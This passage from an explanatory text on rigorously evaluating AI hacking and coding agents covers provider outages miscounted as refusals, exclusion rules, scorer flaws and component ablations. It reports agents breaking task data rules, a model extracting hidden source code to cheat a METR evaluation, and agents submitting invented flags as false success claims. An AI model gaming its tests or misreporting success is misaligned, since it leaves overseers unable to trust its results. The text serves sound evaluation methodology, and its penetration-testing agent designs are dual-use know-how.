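9. Report how many runs started, and how many the evaluator repeated or excluded for each agent.

Several of these steps match a checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025). They applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including one for hacking, and found that seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

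### Keeping conditions equal

Erdem intended to run every model at a temperature of 0.3. But the scaffold never sent this setting to Anthropic, so Claude Sonnet 4 ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Erdem discovered this only after the trial, by checking the scaffold's code. Erdem could have seen the error in the first run from a log of the requests sent.

Because of this difference, Erdem excludes Claude when comparing how varied the attacks were but includes it when comparing success rates, reasoning that temperature shouldn't systematically raise or lower them. That assumption is doubtful, since DeepSWE-preview's score fell by more than 10 points when Bjarnason and colleagues lowered its temperature to 0.

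The scaffold also gave the models different amounts of conversation history. Qwen, which ran locally, got all of it, while the three hosted models got only the opening messages and the ten most recent ones. This could affect one of the study's more interesting findings. In 57 runs, the qwen agent found login details on the file server and tried them on the remote-login service, though nothing in the prompt had suggested it. The GPT-4o-mini agent did so in 49 runs, and the Claude and Gemini agents never did.

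A longer history may have helped qwen, but it can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, which had the same short history as Claude and Gemini. The order of the attacks may matter more. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file server first in 82% of its runs, so the login details were probably still among its recent messages when it moved on to the login service. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would have to run all four models with the same history length.

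The Claude and qwen agents attacked one cloud server, and the Gemini and GPT-4o-mini agents attacked another, which Erdem built later from the same configuration. Any difference between the servers could therefore look like a difference between models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided this problem in their 312 runs by running every combination of model and scaffold on every machine.

Erdem also tested the models one after another, with all of Claude's runs in a single seven-hour block. Anthropic's service became overloaded during that block, which damaged a large part of the Claude data. If Erdem had spread Claude's runs evenly over the roughly 45 hours that all four blocks took, only about 15 would have fallen in those seven hours. A simple way to spread the runs is to divide the trial into rounds in which each agent makes one run, with a new random order for each round.

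Even without interleaving, an evaluator can check whether results change during a trial. The Claude agent exploited the web shop in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. A decline this large is very unlikely to be chance and suggests that something outside the agent changed. The other three agents showed no such trend.

### Starting every run from the same state

Erdem rebuilt the target only once per batch of runs. A scanning tool on the attacking computer also saved its findings and reused them in later runs. Only the first run against each of the two servers started without saved findings, and the other 398 started with findings from earlier runs.

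Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and didn't change the number of steps. It was probably harmless here, but the runs weren't strictly independent. An agent's own history can be empty while its tools still hold the results of an earlier attack, so the same oversight could turn failures into successes in a trial with a tight time limit or a tool that stores passwords.

When Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source hacking scaffolds in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, they restored the target's original image and cleared the agent's history before every test. Zhu and colleagues also ask evaluators in their checklist to clear old data between tasks. One of their examples is KernelBench, a benchmark for writing graphics-processor code, which left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

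The scaffold affects the results even when the target is reset, and it is part of what the trial tests. Erdem's prompt named the tools to use and listed the attack stages in order. When a model repeated itself or spent three steps in a row on the same attack, the scaffold directed it to move on. These features are legitimate, but they probably raised the success rates, and they limit what the trial can establish about the models themselves.

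Erdem found no refusals in the 400 logs, but every prompt described the attack as an authorised security test. If a model had refused in the first two steps, the scaffold would have repeated that the test was authorised and prompted it again. The trial had no runs with a different description, so it can't show how often these models would refuse to attack a system.

### An outage that looked like refusals

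In the first draft of the study, Erdem reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had refused in 42% of its runs, but the scaffold had recorded a refusal whenever Anthropic's overloaded servers rejected a request. This happened to 91 of the agent's 1,135 requests. Readers could have mistaken these errors for evidence that the model's safety training worked some of the time. The scaffold sent another request if the rejection came in the first two steps and ended the run if it came later. It was programmed to wait and retry after one other kind of provider error, but not after this one.

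Erdem used the saved logs to correct the mistake. All 91 entries contained an identical error message. The rejections took half a second on average, compared with two to five seconds for real answers, so the model had probably never processed those requests. In one run, the agent had already carried out four steps of the attack under the same prompt when the supposed refusal came. Other developers reported the same error that day.

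If the logs had stored only the label "refused", nobody could have told a real refusal from an overload error. Saving the provider's exact response and assigning the label afterwards is therefore safer. A refusal results from the model's training, while an overload error depends on how busy the provider is, so a combined count doesn't show how often either one happens.

### 61 of 100 or 58 of 58

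The correction does not settle how to count the runs that the outage affected. At least one overload error occurred in 42 of Claude's 100 runs. Three of those runs still ended in full success, and the other 39 failed. All 58 runs without errors were full successes, bringing the total to 61.

| Rule | Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run, with interrupted runs as failures | 61 of 100 | 51% to 70% |
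| Leave out every run with an overload error | 58 of 58 | 94% to 100% |

The 61% is the success rate that night of the complete system, including Anthropic's servers and a scaffold that didn't retry. Someone who depends on such a system might want this kind of figure, but seven hours around one outage are a poor sample of a provider's usual reliability. The 100% is the agent's success rate on this target when the provider was working, and is the better figure for judging what the agent could do and comparing it with other agents.

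The choice also changes the ranking. The Gemini agent is 24 points ahead of the Claude agent when every run is counted. Leaving out the affected runs puts the Claude agent 15 points ahead, and two equally good agents would produce a result that one-sided less than once in a thousand trials. This doesn't prove that Claude Sonnet 4 is the better model for the task, because the agents still differed in temperature and machine. But the data don't support the conclusion that the Gemini model is better, which a reader would draw from the main results.

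Erdem keeps the 61% and argues that the outage didn't bias it, because the errors had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. That would be a reason to exclude the affected runs, but the 61% counts them as failures, which lowers the rate. Erdem also calculates a wider margin of error by treating the 61 surviving runs as the sample and using a success rate of about 60%, which is inconsistent because all 61 of those runs succeeded.

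An exclusion rule should depend only on whether the error occurred. Removing only the runs that the outage ruined would give 61 of 61 here, but that rule keeps an affected run that succeeded and drops one that failed. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and 40 of its 100 runs contain a harmless error. On average, 20 of those 40 runs fail. Dropping them leaves 50 successes in 80 runs, which raises the measured success rate to 62.5% even though the errors had no effect on the agent.

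Excluding every run that hit an error, whether or not the agent succeeded, can favour short runs, because long runs send more requests and so have more chances to hit one. If 8% of requests failed at random, a run of 4 requests would avoid errors 72% of the time and a run of 16 only 26% of the time. An agent whose failures take longer than its successes would then look better than it is. Repeating affected runs until one is free of errors creates the same bias. In Erdem's trial the errors came in clusters, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

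The best solution is for the scaffold to wait and resend the failed request so that the run can continue. Erdem recommends such retries for future trials. When it is too late to retry, an evaluator can at least report the lowest and highest possible success rates. Here the rate is 61% if none of the 39 interrupted runs would have succeeded and 100% if all of them would have.

Erdem's software also deleted and repeated any run that it classified as a total failure of the provider's service. So a provider error could count as the agent's failure if it interrupted a run, but be left out of the results if it ruined the whole run. A written rule would have treated both cases the same way.

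### Repeats, timeouts and crashes

Most written rules distinguish problems that the agent caused from problems that it didn't. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for running many agent benchmarks, evaluators repeat a run after a provider outage, a failed login to the provider, a sandbox that didn't start or a damaged results file, but not when the agent runs out of time, refuses the task or fills its context window. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate particle-physics software, researchers similarly repeat a request that the provider rejected but count a malformed answer from the model as a failure.

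"Timeout" can mean either that an agent used up its allotted time or that a provider didn't answer a request. HEPToolBench repeats the measurement if the provider doesn't answer, while Harbor counts it as a failure if the agent runs out of time.

A slow provider makes it harder to tell whether the agent or the provider caused a failure. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents have an hour to repair a faulty computer service. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ran out of time or steps in more than a third of its failed runs, which the researchers attribute to slow service from its provider. If the log records how long the agent waited for each answer, the evaluator can exclude that time from the limit, or at least report how much of the hour it used up.

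Running out of time or steps also doesn't prove that the agent failed. This happened in 325 Incident-Arena runs, but in 8 of them the agent had already repaired the service. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8% of timed-out runs passed on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because the scorer still checked the state the agent had left the computer in. In Erdem's trial, the GPT-4o-mini agent reached the step limit in 72 runs, and in 49 of them it had already exploited all three services but didn't stop.

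A run can end normally without achieving anything. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested small models in five scaffolds and found 85 runs that ended without a reported failure, although the agent had written none of the files it was supposed to produce. In 40 of them, the transcript didn't contain an error message either. Trials therefore need to record the ending and the result separately, taking the ending from the scaffold's log and the result from an inspection of the target.

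*Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of all Terminal-Bench runs because of infrastructure failures. Such exclusions don't bias a comparison if failures affect all agents equally, but an agent that opens many connections or uses a lot of memory may crash its environment more often than others. Readers can judge this only if the exclusions are listed separately for each agent. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) includes a table that does this for agents that carry out tasks for consumers. The researchers also kept the record of every original run alongside the repeat that replaced it.

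Some evaluation software repeats runs without notifying the evaluator. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that agents do, describes a program that restarted the run after any error, up to five times, and kept only the last attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of its runs, fails in 20% and crashes the program through its own mistakes in the remaining 30%. Automatic restarts would raise its reported success rate from 50% to about 71%. The researchers changed the program to make a single attempt and excluded no runs from their statistics. Counting every run is sensible in a study of harm, because an agent may do damage before it crashes the program.

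### Invented flags

An agent can also end a run by claiming a success that never happened. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, eight of the 13 hacking scaffolds produced an invented flag on at least one of the 22 tasks. Six did so with the study's main backbone model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, on between one and nine tasks each. The other two did so only when the researchers replaced that model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The total of eight therefore combines results from several models, and using a stronger model doesn't solve the problem.

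Most of these errors came from text that looked like a flag. In one task, the target's home page contained encoded text that decoded into a short phrase in curly brackets. Several agents submitted this phrase and stopped, although the real flag was elsewhere. Another agent had already completed the most important part of an attack. It then sent the target a test message in the format of a flag and mistook its own message in the reply for the real flag.

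In other cases the scaffold was at fault. Some scaffolds search the model's output for anything in the format of a flag and submit it automatically. When one model wrote a placeholder with three dots between the brackets, the scaffold ended the run, although the model hadn't claimed finding anything. Scaffold developers can fix such errors with a stricter check, while Peng and colleagues think misread text will be hard to eliminate.

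Invented flags don't raise an agent's score, because they don't match the planted one, and they may lower it, because the agent stops while it still has time to find the real flag. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand whether a wrong submission ends the run, and apply the same rule to every agent. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no planted string to check against, so a company that uses such an agent to test its systems could receive a report of a break-in that never happened.

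### Mistakes in the scorer

A faulty scorer can credit an agent with attacks that didn't succeed. Zhu and colleagues found two such faults in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack web applications with known weaknesses. For one type of attack, the scorer only searched the database's log for a certain command and counted a success even if the database had never carried it out. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%. For another type, the agent was supposed to make the application contact a particular server, but the agent could contact that server itself. When the researchers closed this shortcut, success rates fell by 10%.

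They discovered the shortcut because agents passed this part of the test in every trial run, which seemed suspicious. The checklist recommends looking for such outliers in a pilot. If every agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hardest tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

Another easy way to test a benchmark is to run an agent that does nothing. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes requests the agent should decline, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. For these, the scorer checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty answers passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent would succeed on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

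### Runs that break the rules

Sometimes the scorer works correctly, but the agent gets its result in a way the task forbids. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the agent broke the task's data rules in 10 of the 312 runs. In five, it trained its program on flights meant only for checking progress. In the other five, the program used information from other flights in the same batch to make each prediction.

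These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Leaving them out barely changed the differences between the agents' averages, but it lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Anyone choosing the best-scoring program from all the runs would therefore have picked one that broke the rules. Its high score may have been partly real, since the forbidden data came from the same year as the flights in the final test.

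The researchers found the violations by tracing how every finished program used the data and then reading each suspicious case. They also tried a simpler check, flagging programs that did much better on the visible flights than on the hidden ones, but it would have excluded two runs that had followed the rules and missed two that had trained on forbidden data. Scores alone are therefore not a reliable way to detect rule-breaking. An audit that looked only at failures would have missed the problem entirely.

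Auditing takes a lot of work. Peng and colleagues had more than 15 people read over 1,500 logs in four months. If that is too much, it makes sense to read all the successes, which are often few in hacking trials, and a random sample of the failures. Prevention can take even less work. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggest keeping the correct answers behind a program that returns only a score, so that an agent can't train on them.

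When agents often break the rules, the choice of how to count those runs can affect the result more than anything else in the evaluation. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

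| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This measures how much of the work the model completed legitimately, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success measures what the model could achieve in an environment with the same weaknesses. Leaving the attempts out can bias the result, because the model didn't cheat at random. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval.

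METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concludes from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model isn't far ahead of its competitors. More runs of the same tasks would narrow each estimate's interval but leave most of the gap between the estimates, because the gap comes from how success is defined.

In a hacking trial, it is harder to tell a solution from a cheat, because the task itself is to find a way in that the owner didn't intend. If the agent exploits a weakness in the target that the organiser had overlooked, most evaluators would accept the attack. If it reads the flag from the evaluation software's files, it hasn't broken into the target. The rules should therefore name the machines that the agent may attack and state whether unplanned routes count. If it is still unclear from the logs whether a run counts, the evaluator can publish the result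 under each interpretation, as METR did.

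## Removing components to explain an agent's success

A trial can show that an agent succeeds in 85% of its runs without showing why. The scaffold may include a planner, a memory, special tools and a store of reference documents, and its developers usually want to know which of these are worth keeping. The standard method is an *ablation*, in which the evaluator removes one component, runs the agent again and compares the success rates. The difference estimates what the component adds, provided that the model, the other components, the tasks and the budget stay the same. If the evaluator also rewrites the prompt or allows more steps, the difference measures the combined effect of all the changes.

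Removing a component shows its effect only in the configuration the evaluator started from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a search tool that helps only when another component summarises its results. Removing the search tool from the full agent shows how much the tool helps when the summariser is present, but not how much it would help without the summariser.

### One component, two values

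Suppose an invented hacking agent has two optional components, a set of tools and a knowledge base, which is a collection of documents it can search during a run. The evaluator measures its success rate with every combination:

| | Without knowledge base | With knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 50% | 60% |
| With tools | 68% | 70% |

The knowledge base adds 10 points to the bare agent but only 2 points to the agent that already has tools. The agent may be able to solve some tasks with either component. The *interaction* is the difference between the two effects, here 2 − 10 = −8 points.

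In a *leave-one-out* design, the evaluator starts from the full agent and removes each component in turn. This credits the knowledge base with 2 points and the tools with 10, a total of 12, although together they add 20. In an *add-one-at-a-time* design, the evaluator starts from the bare agent and adds components in a fixed order. The steps always sum to 20 points, but the order determines the split. If the tools come first, they get 18 points and the knowledge base gets 2; in the opposite order, each gets 10.

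A *full factorial* design tests every combination of components, so it includes both orders. The number of configurations doubles with each added component, from 4 for two components to 32 for five. The other two designs need only 6 configurations for five components. Leave-one-out is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether to drop one component from a finished agent.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is a component's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the components. It is 6 points for the knowledge base (the average of 10 and 2) and 14 for the tools (the average of 18 and 10). These values are convenient for dividing the credit because they sum to 20, the gain from both components together. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applied Shapley values to agents' planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules.

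However, the knowledge base's Shapley value of 6 points is an average of two different gains. Adding it to this agent gains 10 points without tools and 2 with them. The Shapley values also don't show how the two components interact. If the tools alone had scored 60% and the knowledge base alone 52%, the values would still be 14 and 6, but the knowledge base would add 2 points without tools and 10 with them. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the evaluator publishes all four scores.

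### Why interactions need more runs

If each of the four scores has an independent error with variance v, the difference between two of them has variance 2v. An interaction combines all four scores, so its variance is 4v. Detecting an interaction therefore takes twice as many runs of each configuration as detecting a difference of the same size between two scores, and it requires running four configurations instead of two.

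On SWE-bench Verified, detecting a two-point difference between two agents typically takes 9 passes of each, or 18 in total. Detecting a two-point interaction would take 18 passes of each of four agents, or 72 in total. However, one statistical advantage of the factorial design is that a Shapley value in this example averages two differences, so its variance is v, half that of a single difference.

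In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in a full factorial experiment: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. These were mostly blocks of instructions in the prompt. Liu ran each combination with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles. The score, F1, measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu then repeated 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds each.

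| Components | F1 in the first sweep | Mean F1 over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools, structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

In the first sweep, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the score of the agent with tools, but together they did little harm, giving an interaction of 0.126. Over ten seeds the interaction was only 0.045, so most of the apparent interaction was probably due to chance. The combination of everything except memory had the third-highest score in the first sweep but the lowest of the eleven that Liu lists from the repeats.

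Liu emphasises that in every setting some smaller combination did at least as well as all five components. That is weak evidence by itself, because the best of 31 noisy scores will usually beat any single one. The repeated runs provide better evidence, because in them the agent with tools alone beat the full agent by 0.056. That difference would arise by chance about 2% of the time, or 5% when the seed that suggested the comparison is excluded. This result covers only one small model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the combinations Liu highlights scored between 0.395 and 0.398.

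Liu also warns against adding components one at a time and stopping when no single addition helps. The warning is sound in principle, because two components can help together even if neither helps alone, but Liu's example doesn't demonstrate this. Liu claims that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method would stop at tools alone, with 22% correct, and miss the best combination, with 43%. But Liu's own results give 33% for tools with reflection, so the search would continue, and adding structured reasoning next would reach the best combination.

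### An ablation of a hacking agent

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues added components one at a time to explain the success of their agent, PentestGPT v2. The agent has three main components. The tool layer provides interfaces to 38 security programs, prepared sequences of actions and a knowledge base. The planner estimates how difficult each line of attack is and abandons the unpromising ones. The memory stores discoveries, such as login details, outside the conversation.

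One study started with a bare agent that had only a command line and used GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode. It tested each version of the agent on XBOW, a set of 104 mostly short web-hacking tasks; on 13 practice machines that each require a complete attack; and on GOAD, a simulated company network with five computers.

| Configuration | XBOW tasks solved | Practice machines taken over | GOAD computers taken over |
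|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| + tool layer | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| + planner | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| + memory (full agent) | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

Deng and colleagues published the ablation without confidence intervals and without saying how many runs it used. In the main comparison, they ran every system three times. The full agent scored 85% on XBOW in its best run and 83% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The last row of the ablation therefore seems to show the best of three runs. With this much variation, reporting the best run instead of the average raises a score by about two points. If the other rows also show the best of three runs and vary as much, the differences between rows are still roughly right.

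Under those assumptions, the difference between two XBOW rows has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The steps of 14, 9 and 8 points are all more than three times that, so all three components probably helped on these tasks. The conclusion is less secure for the planner and the memory, because the standard deviation comes from only three passes and the weaker versions may have varied more. If each row came from a single pass and the within-task variance was 0.11, as for DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and only the tool layer's step would be clearly larger than chance variation.

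Deng and colleagues report that results on the practice machines varied by about one machine between trials. If this is a standard deviation, the difference between two best-of-three results has a standard error of about 1.1 machines. The one-machine gains from the tool layer and the memory could then easily be due to chance, and the planner's two-machine gain is borderline. The total gain of four machines is probably real for these 13 machines, but it is weaker evidence about others. Even if the full agent succeeded on all eight machines that the bare agent did, two equally good agents would split four changed machines 4–0 in one direction or the other 12.5% of the time.

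The GOAD results can't show how much each component contributes to the agent's success. The five computers belong to one network, where access to one can open the way to the next, so they are closer to stages of a single task than to five separate tasks. The full agent took over the same four computers in all three trials, which suggests that its score is stable. But there are no repeated results for the versions without memory or without the planner, and each removal changes the number of computers taken over by at most one.

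### Tools first or tools last

Deng and colleagues conclude that the tool layer matters most on short tasks, while the planner and memory produce the gains on longer ones. The conclusion about short tasks depends on the order in which they added the components. On XBOW, adding the tool layer first raised the score by 14 points, and adding the planner second raised it by another 9. If the planner alone had raised the bare agent's score from 54% to 66%, adding it first would have given it 12 points and left 11 for the tool layer. The two components' effects could plausibly overlap in this way, since Deng and colleagues credit both with reducing wasted trial and error.

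On GOAD, the order in which components were added could make the tool layer look less useful than it is. The tools added nothing to the bare agent, but the extra computer gained by adding the planner may have depended on them. When two components work only together, adding them one at a time attributes the whole gain to the second.

Another of their experiments provides some evidence that tools matter. They gave an older agent, PentestGPT, the tool documentation it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. PentestGPT already had a planner, so better tool support can help an agent that plans. But its model and planner were both weaker than those in the main ablation, and the experiment didn't compare the benefit of better tool support with that of a better planner.

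Deng and colleagues say their ablation disables individual components, but their table shows the effect of removing a single component from the full agent only for the memory, which was added last. To complete a leave-one-out design, they would also need to test the full agent without its tool layer and the full agent without its planner. At the median costs they report, three trials of one configuration on all three benchmarks would cost about $300. A full factorial experiment would need four more configurations. It would also need some redesign, because the memory uses the planner's map of the attack to decide what to show the model.

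Even a full factorial experiment with these three components couldn't show which part of the tool layer produced the 14 points. The interfaces, the prepared sequences and the knowledge base were tested as a unit, so separating their effects would take further ablations within the layer.

### Planning with weaker and stronger models

A component can also interact with the backbone model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, removed the planner from their coding scaffold for four models and left everything else in place. The planner asked the model to write a list of steps, keep it up to date and read it again on every turn. Three of the models were different sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, and the fourth was Mistral-Medium-3.5. These are the results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

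| Backbone model | Success without planner | Success with planner | Cost per task without planner | Cost per task with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that planning raises accuracy for weaker models and saves money for stronger ones, and the trajectories suggest why. Removing the planner raised the share of runs that the smallest model ended before changing any code from 27.8% to 68.6%, and shortened its median run from 40 turns to 5. The largest model rarely gave up early, but removing the planner lengthened its median run from 74 turns to 108, mostly because it spent more time rechecking finished repairs.

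They ran each setting once per task, so run-to-run noise limits what the table can show. If a pass has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the planner's effect on one model has a standard error of 2.1. The smallest model's 11.6-point gain is far larger than that, and it was the only statistically significant effect of planning on success that they found. The largest model's 2-point loss is consistent with anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2, so they haven't shown that the savings come without a loss of accuracy.

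These two effects differ by 13.6 points, with a standard error of 3. Although each configuration had only one pass, the interaction between planning and the model is clear because it is so large and the benchmark has 500 tasks. But the gain for "weaker models" comes from a single model, and the 120B version scored slightly lower with the planner. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, the smallest model solved only four more tasks with the planner, and the 120B version solved no more.

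*Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with older models. It compared PentestGPT, which lets the model write its own plan of attack, with an agent that chooses each step from a fixed plan based on a public catalogue of attack methods. A human tester carried out the commands on ten practice machines, which contained 103 subtasks in total. The fixed plan raised the share of subtasks completed from 13.5% to 71.8% with Llama-3-8B, but only from 75.7% to 78.6% with GPT-4. With GPT-4, the fixed plan mainly improved efficiency, requiring about a third as many queries as PentestGPT.

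On each of the four easy machines, PentestGPT with Llama-3-8B stopped after one or two subtasks, so one early failure kept it from completing most of the later ones. The 60 successes behind the model's 58-point gain are therefore not independent. The experiment also replaced one kind of planning with another, so it can't show how either agent would perform without a plan.

### Removals that break the agent

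Removing a component can make the remaining parts work less well. Fan and colleagues removed their scaffold's special tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving only a command line, and adjusted the instructions to match. The smallest Nemotron model kept calling the missing tools. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its runs ended this way, and its success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.4%. Anyone who runs this model without those tools would face that loss, but much of it occurs because the model learned to call them in training. The largest model did better on both benchmarks with only the command line, and at a lower cost.

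Liu's experiment has a related flaw, which Liu acknowledges. The tool component included the command for submitting a final answer, so agents without tools lacked the normal way to finish a task. This partly explains why none of them scored above 0.10. Tools account for 70% of the components' total influence by Shapley value, but some of that credit belongs to the submission command. An evaluator can avoid this by reading a few trajectories from every reduced agent and checking that it can still complete an easy task.

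### Dummy components and usage logs

Most components add text to the prompt, so removing one also leaves more room for everything else. If the score rises, the component may have given bad advice or just taken up space. To tell which, the evaluator can replace it with a *dummy component* that adds the same amount of text but nothing useful. If the agent does as badly with the dummy as with the real component, the real component's content probably isn't the problem.

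Liu tested whether the length of the components causes the interference by replacing them with meaningless text of the same length. Agents with two real components averaged 0.198, and those with padding averaged 0.031. Liu concludes that the content of the components, not their length, causes the interference. But a score of 0.031 is typical of agents without tools, which suggests that the padding replaced the tools as well. A better control would keep the tools and replace only the components that seem to interfere with them.

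A useful control for an agent's memory provides the same information in a simpler form. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing an agent that receives written lessons from earlier tasks with one that receives the raw records of those tasks and one that receives nothing. If the raw records help just as much, the earlier experience was useful but summarising it added nothing.

The evaluator should also log how often the agent uses each component. Fan and colleagues tested two versions of their scaffold that shortened old tool results to save space, one of which also let the agent retrieve the originals. The version with retrieval scored higher than the other in 15 of 32 comparisons, lower in 14 and the same in 3. Retrieval did not help because the agents rarely used it. With the largest context limit, the logs showed about one use in 140 tasks. The comparison therefore does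 not show that the stored information was worthless.

The agents hardly ever used the retrieval function, so any differences between the versions with and without it at that context limit must come almost entirely from chance or from the extra tool's description in the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, the two versions differed by up to 2.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the smallest model solved 9 of 89 tasks with one version and 15 with the other. This six-task difference is larger than the four tasks the model gained from planning.

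### Equal budgets and equal tuning

A component may raise success only because the agent does more work. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) describes an agent that asks questions to win a game. Its designers added one layer at a time, and only the planning layer produced an improvement clearly larger than the uncertainty from 54 games. They discuss the objection that the planner may have helped only by asking more questions. To test this, an evaluator can allow the agent the same number of questions with and without the component, or the same number of steps and tokens in other tasks.

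Two versions of an agent can have the same step limit but different costs. Both versions of Fan and colleagues' agent could take up to 300 steps, but with the smallest model, the version with a planner cost about four times as much per task. A user could run the version without a planner about four times for the same money. If the user can recognise a correct result, the fair comparison is between pass@1 with the planner and pass@4 without it, which would take repeated runs to measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues in which retrying a model on short programming problems matched more elaborate agents at a fraction of their cost.

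Dollar cost is an imperfect measure of how much work an agent does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated at list prices that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one scaffold and $1.86 with another. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the provider could reuse from earlier requests at a discount. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends reporting what resources a component uses along with what it changes. For an ablation, that means reporting steps, tokens and dollars for every version. Deng and colleagues give the full agent's costs but not those of the reduced versions, so readers can't tell whether each added component also meant more work.

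Tuning can favour the full agent too. Developers usually adjust prompts and settings until the complete system works well, then remove a component without retuning the rest. The remaining settings may suit the reduced agent poorly, which makes the missing component look more valuable than it is. Deng and colleagues tuned their planner's settings on 30 earlier trajectories. In those tests, the subtask completion rate was 73.8% with the chosen settings and 71.2% when the planner gave equal weight to its four signs of difficulty. A similar advantage could account for two or three points of the 9-point difference the planner made on XBOW, but hardly all of it. An evaluator can reduce this bias by giving every version the same amount of tuning on tasks outside the benchmark.

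## What removing a knowledge base shows

Removing an agent's knowledge base is usually a simple ablation because nothing else breaks, but the result is harder to interpret. If the success rate stays the same, the documents may have been useless, the agent may never have opened them, or its backbone model may have been trained on the same information.

Developers of hacking agents have good reason to add documents, because researchers disclose new software weaknesses every day and a language model learns only about those in its training data. The training data may also mention a weakness without giving the exact steps for exploiting it.

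### From document to action

The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and adds the results to the model's input. *VulnBot* (2025) describes a hacking agent with a typical store. The store holds 750-word chunks of text from HackTricks, a public collection of hacking notes, and HackingArticles, a blog with walkthroughs of practice machines. An *embedding model* converted each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

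During a run, the agent's current goal or latest tool output becomes the query. The embedding model converts it into a vector too, and the software picks the stored chunks with the most similar vectors. VulnBot then uses another model to re-sort these chunks by relevance. The most relevant ones go into the backbone model's context before it writes its next action.

Each of these steps can fail. The right document may be missing or out of date. If the agent has to request a search, it may never do so, or it may search for the wrong thing because it has misjudged the target. The search may also return the wrong text. Peng and colleagues point out that the output of security tools often looks the same for two targets except for a version number. The vectors for the two outputs are almost identical, although the two versions have different weaknesses. Searching for exact words avoids this confusion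 but misses documents that use another name for the same program.

Retrieved text also takes up space in the context window. In a test by Deng and colleagues, a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. Even when retrieval returns the right passage, the model may not use it or may apply it incorrectly.

### Six hacking agents with and without their documents

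Peng and colleagues chose six of the 13 open-source hacking scaffolds in their comparison and tested each with and without its knowledge base. All of the agents used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2 as the backbone model. The 22 challenges (9 easy, 9 medium and 4 hard) came from XBOW, which Deng and colleagues also used. Every agent made two passes. A captured flag earned 2, 3 or 5 points depending on the difficulty, and the final score was the total from both passes, with a maximum of 130.

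The flag counts in this table follow from the points that Peng and colleagues published for each difficulty level.

| Scaffold | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Flags in 44 runs with knowledge base | Flags in 44 runs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |
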